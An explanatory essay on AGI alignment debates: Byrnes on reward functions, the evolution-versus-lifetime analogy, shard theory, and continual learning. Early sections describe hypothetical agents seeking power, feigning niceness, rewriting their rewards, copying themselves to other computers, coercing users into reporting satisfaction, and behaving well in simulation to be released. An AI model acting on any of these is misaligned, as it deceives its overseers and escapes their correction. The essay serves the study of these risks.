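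This argument assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. Byrnes acknowledges this in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, writing that agents seek power as a means to their ends chiefly when they have preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or longer from now. An agent rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour would gain much less from taking control. But it would also lack one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents, the ability to make good long-term plans. Byrnes thinks that a firm that gave up this ability would lose to a less careful competitor. This claim concerns markets and regulation as well as algorithms, and he supports it less fully than the rest of his argument.

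Even when the reward function is sound, the value function can also go wrong, because it rates plans before the agent tries them. Byrnes's clearest example of a mismatch between the two is that many people refuse an addictive drug they have never taken. The drug would produce a large innate reward, but they refuse it because they rate the plan of taking it as bad. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

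Here an agent has overruled its reward function and then edited it. This would be admirable in a person, but it is alarming in a machine because a programmer who writes a reward function expects it to determine the agent's goals. Experience usually corrects a bad estimate, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward.

Byrnes's third worry concerns what such an agent would learn from people. He asks readers to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. They can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give them no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people would also feel some desire to join because they have an innate drive to fit in and follow norms, and they would feel it more strongly if they admired Ahmed.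 An agent without social drives would learn the facts but would not gain this desire.

Understanding people better wouldn't change this. Hunters and soldiers have to work out what their targets are thinking, but that doesn't lead them to spare those targets. Byrnes also rejects the idea that an agent which gains by cooperating in 95% of situations will keep cooperating in the other 5%. He concludes that if a powerful agent of this kind seems nice, and nobody has invented new safety techniques, it is almost certainly pretending. The example of hunters and soldiers is convincing evidence that understanding people doesn't produce concern for them. His conclusion about deception also requires the agent to have aims that conflict with those of the people around it and enough foresight to hide them.

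### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton propose using a second neural network to keep their agents' aims in line with what users want. This network would produce the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. It would choose signals that suit the user's goal, such as exam results for someone learning Spanish, and adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user reported being. The agent would learn mostly from the signals, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

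Byrnes illustrates this with a reward that is a weighted sum of 100 measurements, though he isn't sure that it is exactly what Silver and Sutton have in mind:

r = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The agent tries to increase r, while the second network picks the coefficients c that seem to please the user. In the fitness case, the agent might get 1 point for every thousand steps and 0.5 for every hour of sleep. Another 2,000 steps would then be worth four times as much as another hour of sleep. If the user complained of exhaustion, the network could change the coefficients to 0.5 and 2. The 2,000 steps would then earn 1 point and the hour of sleep 2 points, so the agent would start to recommend rest.

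Silver and Sutton expect such adjustments to catch serious mistakes as well. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits those goals, and they accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that agents which work alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand.

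Their proposal would probably work well for an agent that can't do much to its user. Byrnes objects that for a powerful agent, every setting of the coefficients rewards something terrible. If sleep earns more points than steps, the agent can drug the user. Making the user's satisfaction the real goal doesn't help either. Adjusting the coefficients depends on honest feedback, and the agent can score higher by forcing people to report that they are satisfied, or by altering them so that they show fewer signs of distress.

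One reply is that an agent's aims may form before it has that much power. While it is weak, any attempt to pressure the user will fail, and the user will complain. By the time it could succeed, it may have learned to value what users really want and to regard coercion as bad. Byrnes responds that a chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad but, if it is any good, later discovers that giving up the queen sometimes wins. He expects an agent that can run companies and do original science to revise its early lessons in the same way.

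The chess comparison may not hold, because a chess program loses nothing by trying a queen sacrifice in practice, whereas the people in Byrnes's drug example never find out how rewarding the drug is because they have decided not to try it. An agent that had come to dislike coercion could likewise avoid it and never learn how rewarding it is. But this would protect the user only if the agent had acquired the right aim early on. A weak agent gets the same feedback whether it cares about the user's welfare or only about the user's approval, and an agent that cares only about approval has no reason to avoid coercion once it can force the user to approve.

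Silver more recently suggested to WIRED that researchers could watch how agents in a simulation treat each other, including agents less intelligent than themselves, to see what behaviour emerges. This could expose cruelty or indifference while developers can still change the reward. It would reveal much less about an agent that knew it was in a simulation and expected to be released if it behaved well.

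Simulation also weakens a safeguard that Silver and Sutton mention. They write that learning from physical experience takes time, since a drug trial can't finish overnight, and that this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. A simulation can run as fast as its hardware allows, so the limit would apply only to what agents still had to learn in the real world.

### Reward functions and social instincts

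If AGI learns as people do, much of its character will depend on its reward function, and nobody knows how to write a good one. Byrnes says that he doesn't either, but he thinks a good solution probably exists. He has therefore called for a field of reward function design. A researcher in this field would write a candidate reward function in pseudocode and specify the environment in which the agent will learn. They would then work out which behaviour scores highest, including behaviour possible only for an agent far more capable than today's, and what value function the agent is likely to learn along the way. Byrnes has invited Silver to submit his own plan to this scrutiny.

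He is optimistic because humans can do impressive science and still be kind. Something in the brain's reward function must make kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves, and if researchers understood how it worked, programmers might be able to use the same mechanism. On this model, working out how human social instincts function is a safety project, though most people would call it neuroscience. Researchers would look for the cells that respond when a friend is in pain, and ask how innate circuits can recognise a friend in an unlabelled world-model.

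Byrnes suspects that the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking, as well as on what they do and what happens to them. He calls such rewards "non-behaviorist", and they could matter a great deal for scheming. A reward that depends only on visible results gives a bookkeeping assistant the same score for honest accounts and a perfect forgery. A reward that could detect a plan to deceive the auditor would score the two differently, even if the auditor never noticed. However, the assistant might then learn to think about deception in a form that the detector missed. People sometimes do something similar when others' suffering wears them out and they stop letting themselves think about it.

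Interpretability would help build such a detector, but Byrnes warns against relying on it alone. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of learned tricks that are hard to put into words, and an AGI's world-model might contain millions of entries that are just as hard to describe. The world-model would also keep changing as the agent learned.

Few people work on any of this. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 90% of AGI safety researchers focused on language models. Neuroscientists can study social behaviour in animals now, without waiting for AGI, and programmers can try out reward functions on small RL agents. It will be harder to tell whether a reward function is good enough, since a small agent may be considerate only because it isn't clever enough to find a loophole.

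## What human values show about training an AGI

Byrnes is hopeful because people can be both brilliant and kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also draw lessons from humans, but they see a warning. They compare AI training with the evolution of the human species, whereas Byrnes compares it with what happens in one person's brain between birth and adulthood. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve humans.

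| | Evolution comparison | Lifetime comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Natural selection, which changes genes over many generations | Learning in one brain, which changes the connections between neurons |
| Objective | Inclusive genetic fitness: how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations, including copies in relatives | Innate reward, along with accurate prediction of what the senses will report |
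| Product | A genome that builds a brain able to learn | An adult's knowledge, habits and values |
| Supposed failure | People want sex and sweet food, but use contraception and don't try to maximise their fitness | People turn down large rewards that conflict with things they care about |

Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. This refusal counts as a failure in the lifetime comparison, as does refusing an untried drug, but most people would want an AGI to refuse the button too.

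### Evolution as the trainer

In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on an exact loss function doesn't give it the inner goal of minimising that loss, let alone a goal it will keep pursuing in unfamiliar surroundings. Natural selection optimised humans for one simple objective, passing on their genes, but humans don't pursue it. A man who did would, for example, spend his free time donating to sperm banks. Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only case we know about.

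The timing also worries Soares. For most of human history, the desire for sex led to children, so an observer of early humans would have seen that their desires served their genetic fitness well. Modern contraception came late, after technology began advancing extremely fast by the standards of natural selection. Soares expects AIs to end up caring about odd things that merely accompanied reward in training. He is also known for the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. If he is right, tests on today's models could be as misleading as observations of early humans.

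Quintin Pope, a safety researcher who favours the lifetime comparison, replied in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that evolution shapes human values indirectly. It shapes a genome, the genome sets up a way of learning, and that learning produces the values. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts a network's weights directly, moving each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope compares the genome to an AI's training code and the brain's connections to an AI's weights. Natural selection determines very little about the brain's connections, so every child has to learn almost everything again.

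Yudkowsky uses ice cream as an example of humans wanting something that evolution never selected them to want. On Pope's account, a child eats ice cream, gets a reward, and wants more. He treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs in different environments, whereas the question about AI is how one trained system behaves when its situation changes. Pope expects two separately trained systems to differ more than one system would across two situations, so he thinks people who treat human history as a single training run will be too pessimistic. He adds that natural selection couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, while developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it.

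Pope's most persuasive point is that no ancient human could value inclusive genetic fitness, because none had the concept, and natural selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. A language model has read about honesty many thousands of times before anyone starts to reward it for being honest. The human failure to pursue fitness is therefore poor evidence that a language model will fail to pursue honesty. The point is less reassuring about agents that learn without human data, like those David Silver's company plans to build, because they might receive rewards for a long time before they had any concept of honesty.

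Pope also noted that there are billions of people to study but only one history of human evolution, and that researchers can observe people learning now. He put about 60% of his weight on human learning as evidence about how values relate to training, about 4% on evolution, and the rest on other sources, including current machine learning. He later said he had shifted a good deal of weight to current machine learning, so the 60% is a poor guide to his current view. Steinhardt gave evolution slightly more weight than humans.

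### Did human progress involve a sharp left turn?

Pope has a separate explanation for the burst of human technology. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. Through most of animal history, he argues, all this learning was lost at death. If human culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of it, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning each time they adjust a design, so he sees no similar speedup available to AI from preserving learning that was previously lost. He still thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly for other reasons, such as AIs repeatedly improving their own training data.

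Pope's contrast between humans and other animals is too sharp, since many animals also learn from their parents. Humans may have differed in that each generation could pass on more than it had received. Most of Pope's explanation would still hold, but he concluded from it that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting the pace of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to everything else. The same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

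That objection is fair, but evolution shows only that an optimiser can produce capable agents that don't share its objective. It provides very little evidence about how often gradient descent will do this, or how far the agents' aims will be from the training objective.

The evolution comparison fits better if AGI is a human-like learner, because its developers would specify its reward, as the genome does for humans. Unlike natural selection, they could correct the reward while the agent was learning. But an agent that learned for years between redesigns would be much closer to the conditions that Pope says produced the human burst.

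*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the claim that evolution failed to align humans. Human intelligence has enormously increased the human population, which is success in evolutionary terms. The essay also argues that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing, there should be traces of extinct civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants. The population growth is good evidence that agents can serve an objective for a long time without aiming at it. The absence of such traces is weaker evidence, because species able to build cities may be rare.

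Success so far might not last, either. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one speaker asks why people would bother to keep their DNA if some other format suited them better. Simplicia, the more optimistic speaker, answers that engineers routinely train deep learning systems for very specific tasks. Training does often produce the behaviour engineers want, but Yudkowsky worries about what a system will do once it has options it never had in training.

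### The case for studying people

Alex Turner, who has worked closely with Pope, thinks researchers have neglected the evidence in individual human lives. In 2022 he took up Arbital's problem of how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program's goal has to be about real diamonds rather than its own sensor readings, and has to stay that way even after the program revises its model of physics. Theorists had looked for solutions using idealised agents such as AIXI. Nobody knows whether AIXI could have such a goal, but Turner pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so some process must have produced that concern.

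Turner asks readers to imagine an alien who says that its species solved the alignment problem long ago by training computers made of protein, meaning people. The training used crude rewards, such as a signal for certain carbohydrates. The alien has forgotten the details, but it leaves a few billion of these computers behind. Turner thinks many safety researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how the aliens got so far.

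The genome can't contain a circuit for a particular dog or daughter, yet people regularly come to love both. Turner wants to understand the process that forms such values well enough to choose its result, whether that is concern for diamonds or for humanity. He doesn't infer from the many people who turn out well that AGI will too. Supporters of this approach compare it to studying birds to learn principles of flight that also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

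One commenter compared Turner's claim to saying that nuclear forces hold untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help anyone build a power station. Another doubted that anyone values diamonds for what they are chemically, since much of their appeal comes from marketing and scarcity. If people who say they care about diamonds mostly care about status, human learning attaches values to real objects less precisely than Turner's example suggests. Love for a child is a better example because it is harder to explain as a desire for something else, though evolution also had strong reason to supply a dedicated drive for it.

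### How shard theory explains values

Turner and Pope call their account shard theory. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and makes a friend smile, which triggers a reward. The person's brain then identifies the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and strengthens them so that they come more easily in similar situations. The theory calls this process credit assignment. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which can make them more inclined to visit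 the friend in hospital even if the friend is too ill to smile.

Several shards can be active at once. If the friend has a party the night before an exam, the friendship shard favours going and a shard formed by success at school favours staying home. Turner and Pope describe how the brain settles on a plan as a kind of bidding between shards.

In this theory, values depend heavily on experience and also on the order of learning. A child first learns by prediction that the world contains people and lollipops. Reward can then strengthen thoughts about them, but not thoughts about genetic fitness if the child has never had any. The child therefore comes to value people and lollipops, and needn't value reward itself. Turner extends this claim to artificial agents. If it is correct, a crude reward function might be enough to produce good values, provided the agent has the right concepts and experiences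 when the rewards arrive. Developers would then have less need for the precise reward functions that Byrnes wants researchers to design.

Pope expects values formed like this to survive large increases in ability. He argues that if someone who loves dogs gained great power over the future, they would be very unlikely to eliminate dogs. That seems right, but dogs could survive and still be treated badly. Dog lovers already breed dogs that struggle to breathe because they like the shape of the face. Pope accepts that the result would depend on who got the power, and that many people would damage themselves by recklessly editing their own minds.

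People also tend to decide afterwards which of their values were the real ones. Before effective contraception, many people wanted both sex and children. Some of their descendants kept the desire for sex but lost the desire for children, and now regard this as faithful to what people really wanted. People surveyed in an earlier century might have given very mixed answers about what they really wanted. Human values may look more stable in retrospect than they were.

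*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation or an action with a reward, but the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For example, someone may give up meat after reading an argument about farming, although nothing has ever rewarded them for refusing it. Defenders can reply that the argument appealed to an existing shard, perhaps one that began with a childhood pet. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test unless they can predict which arguments will persuade whom.

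*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* includes a further objection to copying the process, which is that evolution and learning under similar conditions could produce many different sets of values. These might lead to similar behaviour in ordinary life, but a future optimised for one set would be terrible by the standards of another. The reply there is that Pope wants to recreate only the part of the process that matters, not rerun evolution, but researchers would first have to know which part that is.

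### Does kindness need its own drives?

Byrnes agrees with Pope that the lifetime comparison is better. He is less optimistic because he traces kindness to specific innate drives, which an AGI would lack unless its developers supplied them.

In the smile example, the friendship shard forms because a smile is rewarding, but the example doesn't explain why it is, and this is where the disagreement lies. If a baby's brain treats smiles as rewarding from birth, shard theory already relies on a social drive, and a developer who left that drive out would get a different result. If a baby instead learns to like smiles because they come with milk and warmth, friendship could grow from rewards that aren't social, as Turner and Pope's talk of crude reward circuits might suggest.

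Byrnes cites psychopathy as evidence. People with strong psychopathic traits grow up in ordinary societies and have many of the experiences that supposedly teach everyone else to care, but they feel little guilt or concern. Many of them understand other people well enough to charm and manipulate them. This is good evidence that intelligence and human company aren't enough to produce kindness.

It is less clear that a missing drive causes psychopathy. A child might respond normally to other people's distress but rarely pay attention to their distress, or might learn unusually little from punishment. Harsh treatment in childhood may also contribute. Twin studies indicate that genes account for some of the differences between people in psychopathic traits, but a gene could act through any of these causes. Psychopathy is also evidence only about what kindness requires in a human brain. A language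 model that imitates considerate people might behave well for a different reason, so it would need separate tests.

For an agent that learns entirely by trial and error, Byrnes's view seems safer to plan around, because developers who leave out essential social drives may build a very capable psychopath, while those who include unnecessary ones waste some effort.

### Strangers, animals and institutions

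Even people with normal social drives often aren't very kind to those who can't retaliate. Every year people slaughter tens of billions of land animals for food, many of which lived in cramped sheds. Sceptics of the human example suspect that people treat each other well largely because they have similar amounts of power. Someone who could destroy any opponent from childhood on would probably not become a considerate adult, and an AGI might have that sort of advantage over everyone.

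Defenders point to parents, who have enormous power over small children and mostly use it lovingly. Some people also give up meat for the animals' sake. These cases show that people can have great power over others and still care about them. But parental love supports Byrnes's view more than it supports a theory of crude rewards, and concern for animals may be an extension of parental love, as when owners call themselves their cat's mother.

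Some of Turner and Pope's supporters see the variation between people as a reason for hope. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes a large difference, they argue, researchers who understood the mechanism could increase kindness much further. But selecting for kind behaviour also selects for people who are good at appearing kind. The kindest person in 1,000 is also still human, and may not show how the same mechanism would work in something far more powerful.

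Much decent behaviour comes from social norms and institutions rather than kindness. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that these constraints make it "tolerably safe" to delegate work to people, and that AI systems remain free of them. A firm that hires a bookkeeper, for example, checks references, requires a second signature on large payments and pays for an audit, and the bookkeeper knows that embezzlers go to prison. Someone who studied only the bookkeeper's brain would miss much of why the bookkeeper doesn't steal.

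This weakens any argument that infers good human values from good human behaviour. Institutions don't explain all good behaviour, since people also return lost wallets when nobody would know if they kept them. But institutions do explain why a society can function with some psychopaths in it. They work partly because no single person can overpower everyone else, and because auditors can usually follow what bookkeepers do. Voudouris and colleagues worry about the second condition because AI systems produce more work than people have time to check, and some of it is beyond the checkers' expertise. They therefore want research on making human supervision more reliable, including on reviewers' biases, limited attention and conflicting values.

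### Findings that could settle the dispute

Research on babies could test the disagreement about smiles. If newborns find smiles and voices rewarding before they can have linked them with food or warmth, that would support Byrnes's view. The support would be stronger if neuroscientists found innate circuits that respond to another person's distress, and if weak early activity in those circuits predicted later callousness, even among children with similar upbringings. If children who began with weak social responses grew up to care about others as much as anyone, given the right experiences at the right ages, that would instead favour the view that human values rely on cruder rewards.

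Shard theory also implies that a person's values should depend on what they were thinking about when they were rewarded. Researchers could test this by following children for years and trying to predict from such moments which people, animals and activities they will care about as adults. If the predictions worked, developers would have reason to plan an AGI's early experience as carefully as its reward function. If genes or later reasoning predicted adult values much better, the theory would be a poor guide for developers.

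Studies of child development can't show how gradient descent works, but studies of people who suddenly gain power or wealth could bear on Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that good behaviour won't survive a large increase in ability. If such people often abandoned commitments that had seemed firm, the fear would look more reasonable. If most of them went on caring about the same things, Pope's expectation about the dog lover would have better support, though only for gains in power that humans can have. Researchers would also need to compare people who still answer to courts, colleagues and voters with people who don't, or they might mistake the effect of institutions for strong values.

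## Whether language models can become human-like learners

Lessons from human learning would apply much more directly to language models if developers could make them learn as people do. Fixed-objective training and human-like learning would then be two stages of the same technology, because developers would first train a network on human text and then let it keep learning.

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a language model with frozen weights can't do what a human learner does, however much text is in its context window. He meant this as a narrow claim, which doesn't imply that language models are stupid or will never become superintelligent, and doesn't rule out adding a way to update their weights.

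### Can a frozen network imitate a learner?

Byrnes's standard examples of continual learning are people and RL programs such as AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently changing its weights. The longer it trains, the better it plays, and it finds strategies that nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks that people who work on language models often treat continual learning as a matter of keeping track of information. A person who spends 20 years in a career also gains new ways of thinking, which a 15-year-old could not get from any set of notes.

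Byrnes asks readers to imagine an RL program called a deep Q-network learning the Atari game *Breakout* from scratch. Researchers record a million steps of its progress and train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each move. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to keep improving over another 10 million moves and end up playing far better than anything in the recording. The deep Q-network improved because its weights kept changing, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.

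An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a deep Q-network as it learns, because it could consider every possible program, including the network's own learning rule. A real transformer is limited to what its layers can compute. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates within a session, as von Oswald and colleagues (2022) found. But he thinks that when millions of learning steps build on one another, the only practical way to get the result is to carry them out, and a developer who does that is running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

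Some readers replied that researchers had already trained networks on records of RL agents and found that the networks learned how to learn. In one experiment, the network's score rose faster than that of the RL agent it imitated. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat a villain in a video game. The watcher might win in two attempts, but only by copying the friend's final strategy. A better test would stop the recording well before the agent reaches its best and check whether the network improves beyond that point. The reader who had cited the experiment agreed that its published graph didn't show this.

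Another reader trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. This is a counterexample to the broadest version of Byrnes's claim, but a very small one, because the method only has to track how often it has tried each machine and each machine's average payout, which a network can easily hold in its activations.

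### The linear algebra experiment

In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines that researchers train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, which holds the text the model can use at one time. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions whose answers aren't in the books and couldn't develop the subject further.

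This is difficult because the concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. This definition is useless to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is or how it acts on a vector. The model's weights would stay fixed while it read the book, whereas a student might spend weeks on it and her brain would change as she read, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week could make sense in the fourth.

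Much of the discussion that followed was about how many reasoning steps a transformer can do in sequence. It processes each token through a fixed number of layers, L. A layer can use what lower layers computed for this token and earlier ones, but information can't travel from a higher layer to a lower one. If a model has to work out what a matrix is before it can work out matrix multiplication, and multiplication before eigenvectors, all those steps have to fit within L layers.

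A model can get around this limit by writing. After each pass through the layers, it produces a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so a result from the top layer can influence the bottom one. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore take about T × L steps in sequence. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, it could take a million steps.

Only the token itself passes from a language model's top layer back to its bottom layer. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can convey at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations at a single layer consist of thousands of numbers. High layers can still look up the detailed results they stored for earlier tokens, but the lowest layers have to start again from the tokens.

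Byrnes concludes that writing notes wouldn't solve the model's problem. The notes would just be extra pages of the textbook, which the model would have to interpret with the same weights. The book probably already explains that a matrix represents a way of transforming vectors. If the model can't use that sentence, Byrnes sees no reason it would do better with its own version. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

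One reader replied that RL could teach a model to write notes that its early layers can use. The model might try several explanations of a matrix, including analogies to things it already knows, and learn to switch when one doesn't help. By the end of a good explanation, even fairly low layers might hold a usable representation of the concept, and later passes could look it up. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this and that pretraining might not teach it. The process could also be very inefficient, though humans were also inefficient in developing linear algebra.

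Byrnes's claim covers every possible text, which is hard to establish without a proof or an experiment, and his critic has no example of a model that learned a whole subject this way. They disagree about how much unfamiliar material a model can absorb in one pass if someone explains it well, and researchers could measure that. The answer may matter less for some kinds of work, such as AI research. The critic suggested that AI systems could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because existing concepts still leave plenty of easy improvements to find.

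The closest thing to Byrnes's experiment so far is talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it only on text written before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), they also tested it on problems in Python, a programming language from 1991, after showing it a few example programs. In one problem, they gave talkie a program that encodes messages by shifting each letter along the alphabet and asked it to write the decoder. This requires little more than changing an addition to a subtraction, so even a correct answer wouldn't show that a model can learn programming from its context.

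In a closer test, researchers would give such a model a programming textbook, let it write unlimited notes, and then set it problems unlike any in the book. They would also need a much larger model, since one with 13 billion weights might fail simply because it is weak.

### Keeping notes instead of changing weights

A model might not need new weights to learn if it could write down what it learns. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay that defends this approach, describes a model that, after each task, writes short memories that stay in its context permanently and longer documentation that it can look up. For example, a bookkeeping assistant might keep a memory that one supplier always sends its credit notes late, and file a full account of how it closed the March books.

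The essay estimates how long the space for memories would last. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the model keeps half of it free for the current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, it uses 10,000 tokens a day and fills the space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the memories, compress them and continue. The numbers are invented and deliberately pessimistic. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

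Current models often write poor notes, partly because a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. The essay suggests training them to do better. Instead of scoring the model on a task straight away, developers would have it write notes, give them to a new copy, and set that copy the same task, a similar one or an unrelated one. The reward would be the copies' overall performance minus a penalty for long notes. This is a sketch that the author hadn't tried.

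The essay accepts that notes mainly supply information and that real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next model, but it argues that notes are enough for most jobs. That seems right for jobs like answering a company's phones, where a new employee mostly has to learn facts about the company. It is less convincing for a researcher who has to invent a field, because notes about a new concept help only a model that can understand them.

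The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is also sceptical of notes, though he is more interested in work than in new sciences. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a model can't keep accumulating text from more and more users. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it to new cases. He also estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computation to run models for users, and objects that none of that experience improves the models' weights.

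Tests in 2026 suggest that models did not yet manage their notes well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models sequences of realistic tasks and measured how much they improved with experience, separately from their initial ability. Agents that simply kept earlier work in their context did better than agents with dedicated memory systems. Many agents inferred too much from their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. These results fit the claim in *When Memories Get Good* that models write and use notes poorly, but they give no evidence for its forecast that models will soon do both well.

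*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One of them, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions based on experience without changing its weights. GEPA raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. Notes worked better in a test that used an email app, where a larger model that kept a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts completed 46.5% of three-step tasks, up from 32.4%.

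The methods that changed weights had different problems. Self-distillation trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those it gave before. The model learned three subjects in a row this way and ended at or above its starting score on each. But when researchers used the method to teach it facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia, its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. None of the eight methods did well in every test, although larger models might give different results.

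### Updating the weights after release

Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to a language model that keeps updating its weights, since he would define that as a continual learner. He doubts that a closed group of such models could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them, but he treats this as a separate question. The usual obstacle to continual weight updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned before.

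In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce forgetting by letting parts of a network change at different speeds. A standard transformer has only two speeds. Its attention mechanism, which looks back at earlier tokens, responds to every new token, while its weights never change after training. Their system, Hope, adds speeds in between. Some blocks of weights update after a short stretch of text, so they adapt quickly and soon forget. Others update less often and retain things longer, which can help the system recover what a fast block has lost. Another component computes, from the text it is processing, how strongly to revise its own memories and how much of their old content to keep.

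Behrouz and colleagues taught models two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that relied on its context translated far worse than when it had learned each language separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned both languages in sequence and nearly matched the scores the standard model got when it learned them separately. Hope clearly forgot less, but this test isn't much like the linear algebra experiment, because a new language mostly supplies new words and grammar for familiar concepts.

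Hope's other results were mixed. When the researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch, Hope averaged 58.0 on tests of language and common sense, against 53.4 for a standard transformer. But when they tested models on finding one of many similar entries in a 16,000-token text, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer 61.4%. A system that compresses what it reads can lose details that a transformer can look up.

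Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in *Teaching AI to learn* that such systems are probably "just making the model forget a little bit less" and still depend on people to prepare their data. Behrouz himself doubted his results were enough to solve continual learning. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect interviewed by IBM, also said the results don't resolve forgetting, though he thought spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applied Hope's self-modifying component to images and found that unrestricted updates made it unstable, so it added a control on the size of each step.

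Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI took a different approach. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built on a technique called context distillation, which uses two copies of a model. One copy answers questions with a document in its context, and the other learns to give the same answers without it. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, training minimises

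KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, θ stands for the original weights and θc for the weights that have absorbed the document. This normally takes from several seconds to many minutes per document. Doc-to-LoRA takes less than a second, because Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network in advance to read a document and produce the weight changes directly.

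The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the frozen weights:

W′ = W + αBA

Here W is a matrix of the model's weights, B and A are much thinner matrices, and α scales the change. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, which Doc-to-LoRA produces for each section of a document, contains 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

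Charakorn and colleagues first hid a four-digit number in long stretches of irrelevant text. Their system had been trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet it let the model recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, about five times what fits in the model's context window. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in its context.

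These results show that a language model can absorb a document into its weights almost instantly. They don't test Byrnes's prediction, because the method trains the model to match what it could already do with the document in its context. In the linear algebra experiment, the copy with the textbook in its context would presumably answer badly, and the copy trained to match it would learn to answer just as badly. One reader asked whether adapters as large as the model would count as real continual learning. Adapters of that size could store a new science, but this training method still wouldn't produce one.

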